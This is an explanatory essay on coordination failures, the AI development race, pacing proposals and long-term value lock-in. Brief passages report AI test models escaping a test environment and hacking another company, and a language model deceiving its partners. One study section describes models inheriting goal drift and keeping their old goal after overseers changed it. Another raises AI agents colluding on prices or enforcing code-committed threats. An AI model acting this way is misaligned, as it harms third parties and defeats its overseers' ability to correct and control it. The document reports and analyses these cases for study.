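**Loss of human veto.** Suppose an abusive order must pass through ten officials, each of whom independently refuses such orders 10 per cent of the time. The probability that all ten comply is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If obedient machines replace nine of the officials, it rises to 90 per cent. It is also 90 per cent if the government replaces all ten with copies of one AI system that refuses a tenth of such orders, because the copies all make the same decision. A human veto can also block useful reforms, so removing it is not always harmful.

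Somebody also needs the power to stop AI agents that go wrong. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains how this becomes harder as agents deal with agents from other organisations. A company that runs every agent in a system can change or stop them all. When several organisations share a platform, each controls only its own agents, and on the open internet no central authority governs the whole system.

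The evidence for these four changes is uneven:

| Change | Measured | Argued |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Faster trading shortened price gaps between American exchanges from 97 to 7 milliseconds | AI will change societies faster than their institutions can respond |
| **Scale** | In simulations, large populations of language models settled on the same word every time, while small ones varied | Cheap AI labour will displace people throughout the economy |
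| **Near-identical copies** | Groups of one model showed biases that a single copy did not | Errors in a widely used model will tip whole societies |
| **Loss of human veto** | Some oil-rich states answer less to their citizens, though the cause is disputed | AI officials and soldiers will carry out orders that people would refuse |

The laboratory results on scale and copies come from simple games that have no better equilibrium. They make the mechanisms plausible but do not show how large the effects would be outside the laboratory.

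### How experts rank the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 specialists assessed 24 AI risks in late 2025. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. One of the 24 risks was "multi-agent risks", which covers conflict, collusion and cascading failures among interacting AI systems.

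The five risks that the panel judged most severe were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (mainly the race between AI developers), weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were not among them, nor among the five that participants most often chose as a top concern.

In the survey, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to rights and institutions. The panel's estimates imply a 5 to 10 per cent chance that multi-agent risks cause such an outcome by 2030, assuming that governments and companies take practical, affordable precautions. For competitive dynamics, the estimate was 16.6 per cent without new precautions and 7 per cent with them. For concentration of power, it was 18 per cent without them and 11 per cent with them. The panel therefore saw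 more danger in concentration of power, which critics of gradual disempowerment consider more likely, than in interactions between AI agents.

The categories overlap, which may partly explain the ranking. One participant described multi-agent systems more as a catalyst for other risks than as a separate danger. Another feared that people would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they could not switch them off to find a fault.

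The percentages are expert opinion. Participants rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. They cite an earlier tournament in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent, though extinction is a much narrower outcome than the survey's catastrophes or Duvenaud's "doom". The five-year horizon is also better suited to capturing sudden disasters than gradual disempowerment, which could be well under way by 2030 without having caused a catastrophe by the survey's definition.

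## How systems leave poor equilibria, and what AI adds

The experts in that survey expected practical precautions to cut the danger from competitive dynamics by more than half. Different mechanisms can hold a system in place, and a precaution that works against one may do nothing about another.

| What holds the poor state | What can end it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Every small step makes things worse** (local optimum) | A large step, or a shock that changes the landscape | More small improvements |
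| **Each agent gains at the others' expense** (social dilemma) | Changed payoffs | Promises that nobody enforces |
| **Each agent expects the others to stay** (coordination failure) | A shared expectation that others will move | One agent moving alone |

In February 2014, a strike closed many London Underground stations for two days, so commuters had to try other routes. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems studied their travel records and found that about 5 per cent kept a new route afterwards. Those commuters could have experimented earlier, but each attempt risked a late arrival. The strike was a useful shock, but shocks are unreliable because they can also push a system from a good state into a bad one.

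### Commons that govern themselves

Herdsmen on a shared pasture will graze fewer animals if each extra animal earns them less. In the earlier formula with nine herdsmen, a tax of 0.44 per unit of grazing lowers total grazing from 0.9 to the ideal 0.5. But the herdsmen's combined earnings after tax fall from 0.09 to 0.03, so they gain only if they get the revenue back.

Elinor Ostrom looked for communities that had solved the problem largely by themselves, without the single overarching power that Alexander hopes for. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared commons that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. In the lasting ones, everyone knew the resource's boundaries and who could use it. The rules suited local conditions, and the users could help change them. Monitors were users or answered to them. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Users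 also had an inexpensive way to settle disputes, the state respected their right to organise, and large systems consisted of smaller units that ran their own affairs.

The Swiss village of Törbel had a rule from 1517 that no one could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Anyone could check this by counting cows. The official who caught an offender kept half the fine, which gave officials a reason to enforce the rule.

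Cheaper monitoring can catch more violations, which allows smaller fines to deter them. On Alexander's lake, a farm gains $299 a month by switching off its filter. If the neighbours always notice, a $299 fine is enough to deter it. If they notice one time in ten, the fine has to be almost $3,000, about three times the farm's monthly earnings. AI could make monitoring cheaper by checking sensor readings or satellite pictures.

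In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found that most supported Ostrom's conditions. But the evidence is largely correlational, and villagers who trust one another may find it easier both to write good rules and to protect a pasture.

The slight unselfishness that Alexander's critics rely on would not save the lake by itself, but it would reduce the fine needed to protect it. If farmers valued a neighbour's dollar at five cents, that fine would fall from $299 to about $249. Reciprocity helps more. In a 2001 experiment, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr found that about half the participants gave more to a shared fund when others did, while about 30 per cent gave nothing regardless of what others gave. Suppose that, in the first prisoner's dilemma above, exploiting a cooperative partner feels as bad to players as losing 1.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator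 is then worth 1.5 points instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. The dilemma between two such players becomes a stag hunt, in which both will cooperate if they trust each other to do so. Most groups also need penalties because some people never give.

### How footbinding ended

Footbinding lasted in China for about a thousand years, although it crippled girls. In 1996 the political scientist Gerry Mackie explained its survival as a coordination failure in the marriage market. Families expected brides to have bound feet, so parents who did not bind a daughter's feet risked leaving her unmarried.

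From the 1870s, reformers founded associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Suppose parents value a married daughter with natural feet at 10, a married daughter with bound feet at 6 and an unmarried daughter at 0. Without an association, they should stop binding only if the chance of finding a husband for a daughter with natural feet is at least 60 per cent. If 50 families out of 1,000 make both pledges, their daughters can marry one another's sons. The association only needs enough members to supply suitable husbands, and recruiting them is far easier than persuading most of the region.

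In Ding county, south of Beijing, footbinding went from nearly universal to almost extinct among young girls in about thirty years. Mackie's theory explains both why the practice lasted so long and why it ended so suddenly. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue instead that binding kept girls sitting at spinning and other handwork, and that it declined when factory cloth made that work unprofitable. If they are right, the payoffs changed too, and the pledges explain less of the decline.

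Mackie applied the same theory to female genital cutting, which campaigners have also tried to end through public pledges. In 2015 Charles Efferson and colleagues tested the theory in Sudan. If cutting were a pure coordination problem, either nearly all families in a community would practise it or nearly none would. The researchers found many communities in between, which suggests that families differ in what they want and that a pledge would not lead them all to stop.

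### When bargaining is cheap

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can often use bargaining to resolve the harm they do to one another. Suppose smoke from a factory earns its owner 100 and costs the laundry next door 300. If the law allows the smoke, the laundry can pay the owner 200 to stop, and both gain. If the law forbids it, the owner can't afford to buy permission. The smoke stops either way, and the law affects only who pays. But the two gain only 200 in total from stopping the smoke, so if the law allows it and an agreement costs 250 to negotiate, the smoke continues. Coase stressed that real bargaining is often too expensive to be worthwhile.

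AI agents could lower the cost of negotiating licences. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) propose that agents negotiate the use of creative work on behalf of authors and users. By April 2026 AI companies had signed about 280 licences with rights holders, including a deal with News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million. An illustrator whose picture is worth $2 to an AI company can't profitably hire a lawyer to negotiate, but could use software that does it for a few cents. The proposal is untested, and Jurcys and Fenwick expect such markets to suffer from miscoordination, conflict and collusion between agents, so they want legal rules, technical protocols and human institutions to supervise the markets.

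Cheap negotiation is less effective when many parties share a benefit. Suppose the fish farmers can form a pact at no expense, and its members filter only if doing so raises their combined profit. Since a $300 filter adds only $1 to each farm's profit, the pact needs more than 300 members. With 301, each member gains $1 a month, while each of the 699 farms outside gains $301. The pact stays at this size because the remaining members would have no reason to continue if one left, and a farm that joined would give up $301 to get $2. Together, the farms gain about 30 per cent of what they would if they all filtered.

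A pact that takes effect only when all 1,000 farms have signed removes this temptation, because a farm that refuses gets nothing instead of $700. But the last farm to sign can demand a large payment by threatening to refuse. If software collected all the signatures at once, no farm would be last, though a farm could still announce beforehand that it would sign only if paid.

### Watching each other prepare

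Players who do not trust each other's promises can observe each other's preparations instead. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) models a stag hunt in which two players first prepare to hunt either stag or hare. Each then gets an imperfect signal of what the other has prepared, and either agrees to go ahead or calls for a restart. The hunt begins only when both agree, and each restart slightly reduces the value of the eventual catch.

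Suppose two hunters get 4 each if they hunt stag together and 2.9 each if they both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter 0.1. Both usually hunt hare, but one of them prepares for stag by mistake 5 per cent of the time. The other can prepare for stag every time, go ahead only when a signal shows that the partner is equipped for stag, and restart otherwise. If signals are right 99 per cent of the time and each restart loses 0.1 per cent of the catch, this strategy yields about 3.3, more than hunting hare. If each restart loses 1 per cent, the strategy yields about the same as hunting hare. If the loss stays at 0.1 per cent but signals are right only 90 per cent of the time, it yields about 1.3, because false signals too often lead the hunter to go after stag alone.

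Kuhle proves that, with such occasional mistakes, the probability of ending at the better equilibrium approaches one as signals become accurate and the loss from restarting becomes small, even when hare is risk-dominant. AI agents might come close to these conditions, since they could inspect each other's plans and restart within milliseconds. Preparations may also be harder to fake than the one-word messages that one language model used to deceive its partners in the earlier experiment.

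The result depends on each player being able to refuse to start the hunt. If either player can force it to start without penalty, the poor equilibrium can survive however good the signals are. A high enough penalty for forcing the start restores the result. Kuhle leaves open whether the method would also work in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Commitments written in code

Software may offer a way out of the prisoner's dilemma. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing whether to cooperate. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. With the payoffs from the first section, each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even if they play only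 once.

One extra space in either text would break this arrangement. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld described a more robust program. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating further, so both always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, its average payoff is 0.95, almost as much as the 1 it would get by defecting every time.

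Both schemes require proof that the program each player reads is the one that will run. Reading a large language model's code reveals little about what it will do, so such commitments are more practical for simple software around an agent, such as an account that releases payment only after delivery.

The same techniques can make threats believable. Suppose an agent demands 40 from a company and threatens damage that would cost the company 50 and the agent 10. The company can normally ignore this, because the agent would lose by carrying out the threat. If the agent can prove that its code will attack unless it receives the money, paying becomes cheaper than refusing. The company could protect itself by proving first that its own software never pays, so both sides would hurry to commit. If both succeed, the agent's code carries out the attack and both sides lose money.

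Commitments can also exclude outsiders. Programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves would shut out any newcomer with different code, however well it behaved. Sellers could use programs that keep prices high only while rivals' programs do the same, which would support collusion without a price war. In the pricing experiments, hiding rivals' past prices generally brought prices down, so openness can hurt a seller's customers even though it helps a fishing village. Letting players observe each other's strategies made more outcomes stable in earlier models, as Kuhle notes, but it does not select the good ones.

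### Two versions of the AI race

Developers of the most advanced AI face this problem too. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies warned that AI could soon accelerate its own development beyond human control. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support international work on tools for setting the pace of development. They wanted to be able to slow development but did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

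Their description fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100. They split it equally if both pace themselves or both race, while one that races alone gets 80. Racing can cause a disaster that destroys the market and costs each developer a further amount *L*. The chance of disaster is zero if both pace, 10 per cent if one races and 12 per cent if both do. A developer's average payoff is then:

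| | *L* = 100 | *L* = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pace** | 50 | 50 |
| **It races and its rival paces** | 62 | 42 |
| **It paces and its rival races** | 8 | −12 |
| **Both race** | 32 | 8 |

If a developer would lose 100 in a disaster, racing gives it a higher payoff than pacing whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it would lose 300, it does better by matching its rival's choice, which makes the game a stag hunt. The game changes from one to the other when the loss reaches 220.

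In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that learns its rival has slowed down has a reason to overtake it, so only enforcement or different payoffs can help. In the stag hunt, a developer will slow down if it is at least 71 per cent sure that its rival will too, so trustworthy information could be enough to get both to do so.

Liability could turn the first game into the second. Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the companies, but *L* includes only the developer's own losses. Courts would raise *L* if they made developers pay for more of the harm. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that new AI laws should not weaken existing liability. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability has less effect on the largest disasters.

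### Which game are the developers playing?

Employees who signed the letter described the race differently. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, thinks it is in each company's and country's interest to go as fast as possible, even if humanity would benefit from a slower pace, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, valued the letter for creating common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, and common knowledge is most useful in a stag hunt.

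*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI development is a social dilemma in which each developer always does better by racing. By Dasdan's index, coordination on transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder than it was for nuclear weapons, partly because compliance is harder to verify and entry is easier. The index depends on how each difficulty is scored, and Dasdan presents the work as preliminary. The paper also treats voluntary pauses as not having happened, which is no longer true.

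OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

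These delays are better evidence than public statements, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to slow down. But they don't prove that the race is a stag hunt. In July two OpenAI test models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, so OpenAI had its own reasons to improve security. A company can also gain from a reputation for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually became more interested in those practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that Anthropic's position near the front also speeds up the field.

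The companies' payoffs probably differ. A developer with little fear of disaster will race whatever the others do. In the example, a rival that would have preferred to pace then does better by racing too (8 instead of −12). Information could reassure the developers who are willing to reciprocate, but restraining the others would take enforcement.

### Evaluators, waiting periods and the charge of capture

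*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that every leading developer give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Evaluators could then confirm that a company was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI followed. According to thezvi, neither has provided the full access it promised, partly because evaluators might see trade secrets. OpenAI has also decided to publish its models' progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

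These measures resemble the signals in Kuhle's model, but no developer can veto a rival's training run. Each can force the hunt to start, and in the model good signals are not enough when players can do that. A government with the power to block training could impose the missing penalty.

Amodei's November essay calls for such a power. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the plan's five parts: risk assessments before companies train or internally use advanced models, independent tests that could lead the government to block a model, embedded evaluators, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successor, and safety thresholds that developers must meet before continuing. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator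 Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of compliance, but businesses with many small custom models can't. A $5 million audit takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion, but 50% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a related concern, that Amodei wanted to set the pace of a race Anthropic was winning.

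Sacks's objection is strong against rules for every model but weaker against rules for only the most powerful ones. The waiting period would constrain the leading companies most, because a company six months behind could use the time to catch up. Still, competitors who agree to slow down restrict supply, much as a cartel does, and customers would wait longer for better models. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Public rules and outside evaluators would make it easier to tell whether an agreement was reducing risk or protecting profits.

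### What governments have agreed

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest laboratories endorsed Amodei's September proposal within nine hours. Governments were less willing. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Both described a race they did not want to lose, whatever the other side did.

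On 29 September the companies nevertheless signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. According to Amodei, it recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. Such steps could give the companies better information about one another, but a voluntary accord does little to restrain a company that would rather race. VandeHei and Allen noted that Congress had passed no new law by early December.

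Cooperation between countries is at an earlier stage. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact based on the principle that people must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea on 30 November. A shared principle could reassure governments that would slow down if others did, provided they could check that the others were complying. A government that prefers to race regardless would need a penalty or an incentive to slow down.

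## Whether a poor equilibrium could become permanent

A government that would rather race may resist every penalty and incentive, but no government has yet lasted for ever. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, reviews why states have fallen or changed course. Outsiders defeated some of them. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years, and the Aztec empire fell to the Spanish and their local allies after about a century. Sometimes a regime's own supporters, such as the army, launched a coup or let one happen. New technology also changed what people valued. For example, farming favoured hierarchies, and printing helped to spread Protestantism.

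Rulers also die, and the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the main source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But according to an analysis by Anders Sandberg, the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

A poor equilibrium can outlive the people in it. European states kept arming against one another through changes of dynasty, religion and constitution, because each new government faced much the same neighbours. Permanence could therefore mean that one ruler's goals last for ever, or that the incentives last for ever even as rulers change.

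### What advanced AI could change

Finnveden and colleagues are concerned with lasting goals. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and argue as follows:

1. Computers could store a detailed set of goals without loss.
2. An institution could have AI systems do all its essential work, and could keep them loyal to those goals.
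3. If the institution was already stronger than everyone else, nobody could overthrow it.

"AGI and Lock-In" concludes that an AGI-based institution could pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper claims that this is feasible but not that it is likely.

Storage is the easy part. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has a 1 per cent chance of corruption in a year, and a computer resets every copy to the majority value once a year. With three copies, the chance that the digit changes in a given year is about 3 in 10,000. With eleven, it is about 4 in 10 billion. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart.

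The institution must also apply its old goals to new situations. It could store an AI system that understood what the founders wanted, and start a fresh copy for each hard question. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

The systems that do the daily work have to keep learning, and learning might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them often to a tested state, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and having copies vote on important decisions. An institution that still feared that their goals would change could forbid philosophy or halt technical progress.

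The institution could even assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and if that continued, the yearly cost per person would drop to between $300 and $15,000 after ten years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would be enough, as long as the institution stopped others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or settling space without permission.

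Natural disasters threaten AI systems less than they threaten people. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that one permanently destroys humanity or its civilisation this century at about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a civilisation would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. But AI systems with their own power supply would not need the crops that would fail if dust from an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption blocked out the sun.

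The argument depends on two conditions that do not hold today. The first is that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend. Human-level systems would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods. The second is that the institution has no military or economic equal, which would make it close to a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Finnveden and colleagues write that even then, three things could end its rule: a powerful alien civilisation, the exhaustion of usable resources, or a physical event that disrupts the whole universe.

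They are confident in the claims about storage and dominance but less certain of the claim about lasting loyalty. Leaving aside the possibility of aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects to the condition of dominance. *AGI and Lock-in* imagines most of the world's powers agreeing to set up the institution, which Schliesser says assumes something close to world peace. MacAskill suggests a way dominance could arise without agreement. If AI rapidly improves itself (an "intelligence explosion"), a small lead could let one country or alliance dominate the rest.

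### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill's paper covers more mechanisms than loyal enforcement, and most of them would remove a cause of past change.

| Why regimes changed | What could prevent it | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| **Rulers died** | Digital minds, or medicine that stops ageing | Rulers who live on do not change their minds |
| **The next generation disagreed** | Parents and developers choose their successors' values, and people fix their own | They can control those values precisely |
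| **Soldiers or subjects rebelled** | AI systems enforce the rules | The systems stay loyal |
| **Rivals invaded** | One power dominates, or defence becomes far easier than attack | No later invention favours attackers |
| **New technology upset the order** | Society has made every major invention | Inventions do run out |

If settlers could defend a star system against any attacker, whoever reached it first could keep it indefinitely. The distribution of power at the start of space settlement might then last, even without a single ruler.

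A regime would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Longer terms alone are not enough for escape velocity. Each term must also be safer than the last, by enough that the risks add up to a finite total. If the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each term, its chance of completing ten terms, or about 10,000 years, is 35 per cent, and its chance of lasting for ever is zero. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent and halves each term, the chance of lasting for ever is about 81 per cent.

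MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future will be either good or bad, with even odds today, a one-in-three chance that this century settles the matter completely would reduce expected variance by a third. So would the certainty that this century will shift the odds to about 79 to 21, one way or the other. The estimate is compatible with both cases, and neither implies a poor outcome, since a society could also lock in basic rights.

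The figure is MacAskill's judgment, not the output of a model. In support, he cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that put the chance of AGI at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He thinks explosive growth would more likely than not follow. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three. He also expects people who can entrench themselves to try, as rulers from Pope Innocent III to Stalin did when they purged their opponents. These are reasons to take lock-in seriously, but they would support a figure of a tenth or a half about as well as a third.

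### One ruler or many competitors

Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, distinguishes two ways in which values could stop changing. A lasting power with fixed values could take over the world and forbid all other values. Alternatively, in a stable environment, competition without a ruler could continue until the values that compete best are the most common.

Hanson doubts that a takeover will happen. He argues that immortality does not keep values fixed, since firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and their values still change. He also thinks a power able to take over could arise only if one AI system suddenly leapt far ahead of all others, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* proposes limiting competition between values to leave time for moral reflection. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to do this could itself freeze values,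 probably much sooner than competition would.

Hanson had earlier made a similar criticism of Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this century could be the most important in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky (2021) admitted that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and lacked a detailed technical report. He expected technology to reduce most causes of change, including death, natural disasters and poor control by governments, but not necessarily competition between societies, since a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad.

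Karnofsky relied on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. That report makes a much fuller case that goals could stay stable and enforcement could stay loyal. But it assumes an institution without rivals, so it does not show how competition would end, which Karnofsky thought was the part of the problem technology was least likely to solve.

Local search, social dilemmas and selection mostly support Hanson's competitive route. None of them produces a ruler, and a ruler could end some of the equilibria they create, for example by banning an arms race. Even a slight competitive advantage matters over long periods. If two groups start at the same size and one grows 0.1 per cent faster each year, it outnumbers the other by about 22,000 to one after 10,000 years.

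This assumes that values affect success. If the strategy-stealing assumption holds for agents with any values, then values don't affect success, and whoever had power early on could keep it. Finnveden and colleagues list a similar condition among four that might together stabilise the world's values without anyone trying to do so. The other three are technological maturity, an end to ageing, and an easy way to align AI with any goal.

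A coordination failure can also last without a ruler. The 100 hunters who each make a mistake in 5 per cent of rounds would stay in the all-hare equilibrium for more than 10⁵⁸ years on average, even if they played a billion rounds a second. Real coordination failures end much sooner, because payoffs change or people agree to move together. A ruler can act to prevent such changes, but local optimisation does nothing to stop them.

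### Assistants that hold people back

Values could also change more slowly because of the AI systems that serve people well. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. The assistant learns its user's values from the past and draws the user back towards them, while changing circumstances call for new ones. If circumstances change steadily, the user's values lag behind by

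(*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*)

steps, where *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and *w* is how fast the user learns from experience. With *λ* at 0.1 and *w* at 0.05, the lag is 20 steps without any pull, 40 when *α* is 0.1, and 120 when it is 0.5. If each step were a month, the most strongly influenced users would be ten years behind.

Institutions that follow public opinion then slow down too, which Tomašev and colleagues call "double stagnation". If institutions respond at a rate of 0.05 and the assistants have no pull, society changes at half the pace that outside forces alone would set. At the two strengths of pull above, that fraction falls to a third and a seventh.

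The equations produce a delay rather than permanent lock-in. Once circumstances stop changing, the assistant's representation of its users catches up, and so do the users. After a sudden change, the remaining gap halves about every 32 steps when *α* is 0.1 and every 89 steps when it is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues describe a strongly influenced population as trapped after an extreme shock, but that simulation ended only 120 steps after the shock. They propose an assistant whose influence weakens when its user's values no longer fit the circumstances. A real assistant would first need to know which values did fit, but the simulated one is given that information.

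### Whether competitors would ever settle

Competition may never reach a stable state. In rock-paper-scissors, when most of a population plays rock, paper is the best choice. Once most play paper, scissors is best, and after that rock again. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) describes a study by Sato, Akiyama and Farmer in which players learning this game behaved chaotically and never approached its equilibrium.

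The problem is more general. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that no learning process can lead to exactly the set of Nash equilibria in every game. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) adds that after seven decades of work, researchers know of no practical process that reaches even one equilibrium in every game from every starting point. But the theorem concerns unusual games, and play reliably settles in others, such as the cost-sharing games.

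MacAskill would also count a society as locked in if it kept changing but could not leave a cycle of booms and busts. Hanson has since suggested that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find ways to adapt that do not depend on mass death and fragmentation.

Rapid technical change is a stronger reason to expect poor equilibria to end. If each of 100 major inventions had a 5 per cent chance of overturning the existing order, that order would have less than one chance in 100 of surviving them all. If AI brought those inventions within a decade, equilibria would at first end sooner.

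MacAskill accepts this but compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves wildly before it settles. He expects inventions to run out eventually, and thinks the turmoil would give rulers a reason to build surveillance and other means of control. Finnveden and colleagues add that a coalition already far ahead of its rivals could probably survive any single invention. Both replies hold only if a ruler secures a lead before some invention removes it. Schliesser also notes that technology can multiply values, as writing did, and that MacAskill has no measure of how open the present age is to change.

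### Failure from within

Loyal enforcers might not stay loyal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a fictional hedge fund. The models were told to maximise profit, but received news and messages pressing them to favour companies with low emissions. Over 30 rounds, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal almost perfectly. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had drifted from the goal, and showed them its record. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across these and related tests.

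Stronger models now exist, and each test had only ten runs. But an institution meant to last for millions of years would have many records to pass on. Resetting its AI systems would erase their memories, but before a fresh copy could judge a new case, it would still have to learn what had happened.

Voting among copies of an AI helps only if they err independently. Suppose each of eleven copies has a 10 per cent chance of misreading the founders' goals. A majority will misread them about 3 times in 10,000 if the errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if any argument that misleads one copy misleads them all. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that existing proofs of goal preservation cover idealised agents, and that nobody yet knows whether safeguards would survive a long series of self-revisions.

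Some models were also too slow to change goals. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal from profit to low emissions halfway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. An AI enforcer that behaved this way could keep a rule in force after the people in charge had decided to repeal it.

People would not necessarily regain control if the AI systems turned out to be disloyal. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if developers deploy AGI widely without solving alignment, AI systems with goals nobody chose will probably rule the world, and those systems could use the same methods to stay in power.

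## How much value a competitive equilibrium would cost

Goals that nobody chose could also come to shape the world without a takeover, if agents that pursued them kept winning in competition. The value of such a world would depend on which things are valuable and whether competition rewards them. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two imagined futures that are richer and more technically advanced than the present but have lost most or all of what people care about.

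### Minds that outsource everything

Both futures could contain uploads, computer copies of human brains that can work, earn money and copy themselves. In the first, uploads save money by renting skills from specialist companies instead of maintaining their own. An upload first rents arithmetic, then language, and finally the ability to make decisions about its own life. Uploads that prefer to do everything themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out. Eventually the economy consists of specialised modules. If none of them is conscious, nobody is there to enjoy the great wealth they produce. Bostrom objects to this future because its machines would feel nothing, not because they replace biological people. He thinks a conscious machine could matter just as much as a biological person.

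In the second future the workers are still conscious, but they have given up love, jokes, art, sport and everything else that takes time away from work.

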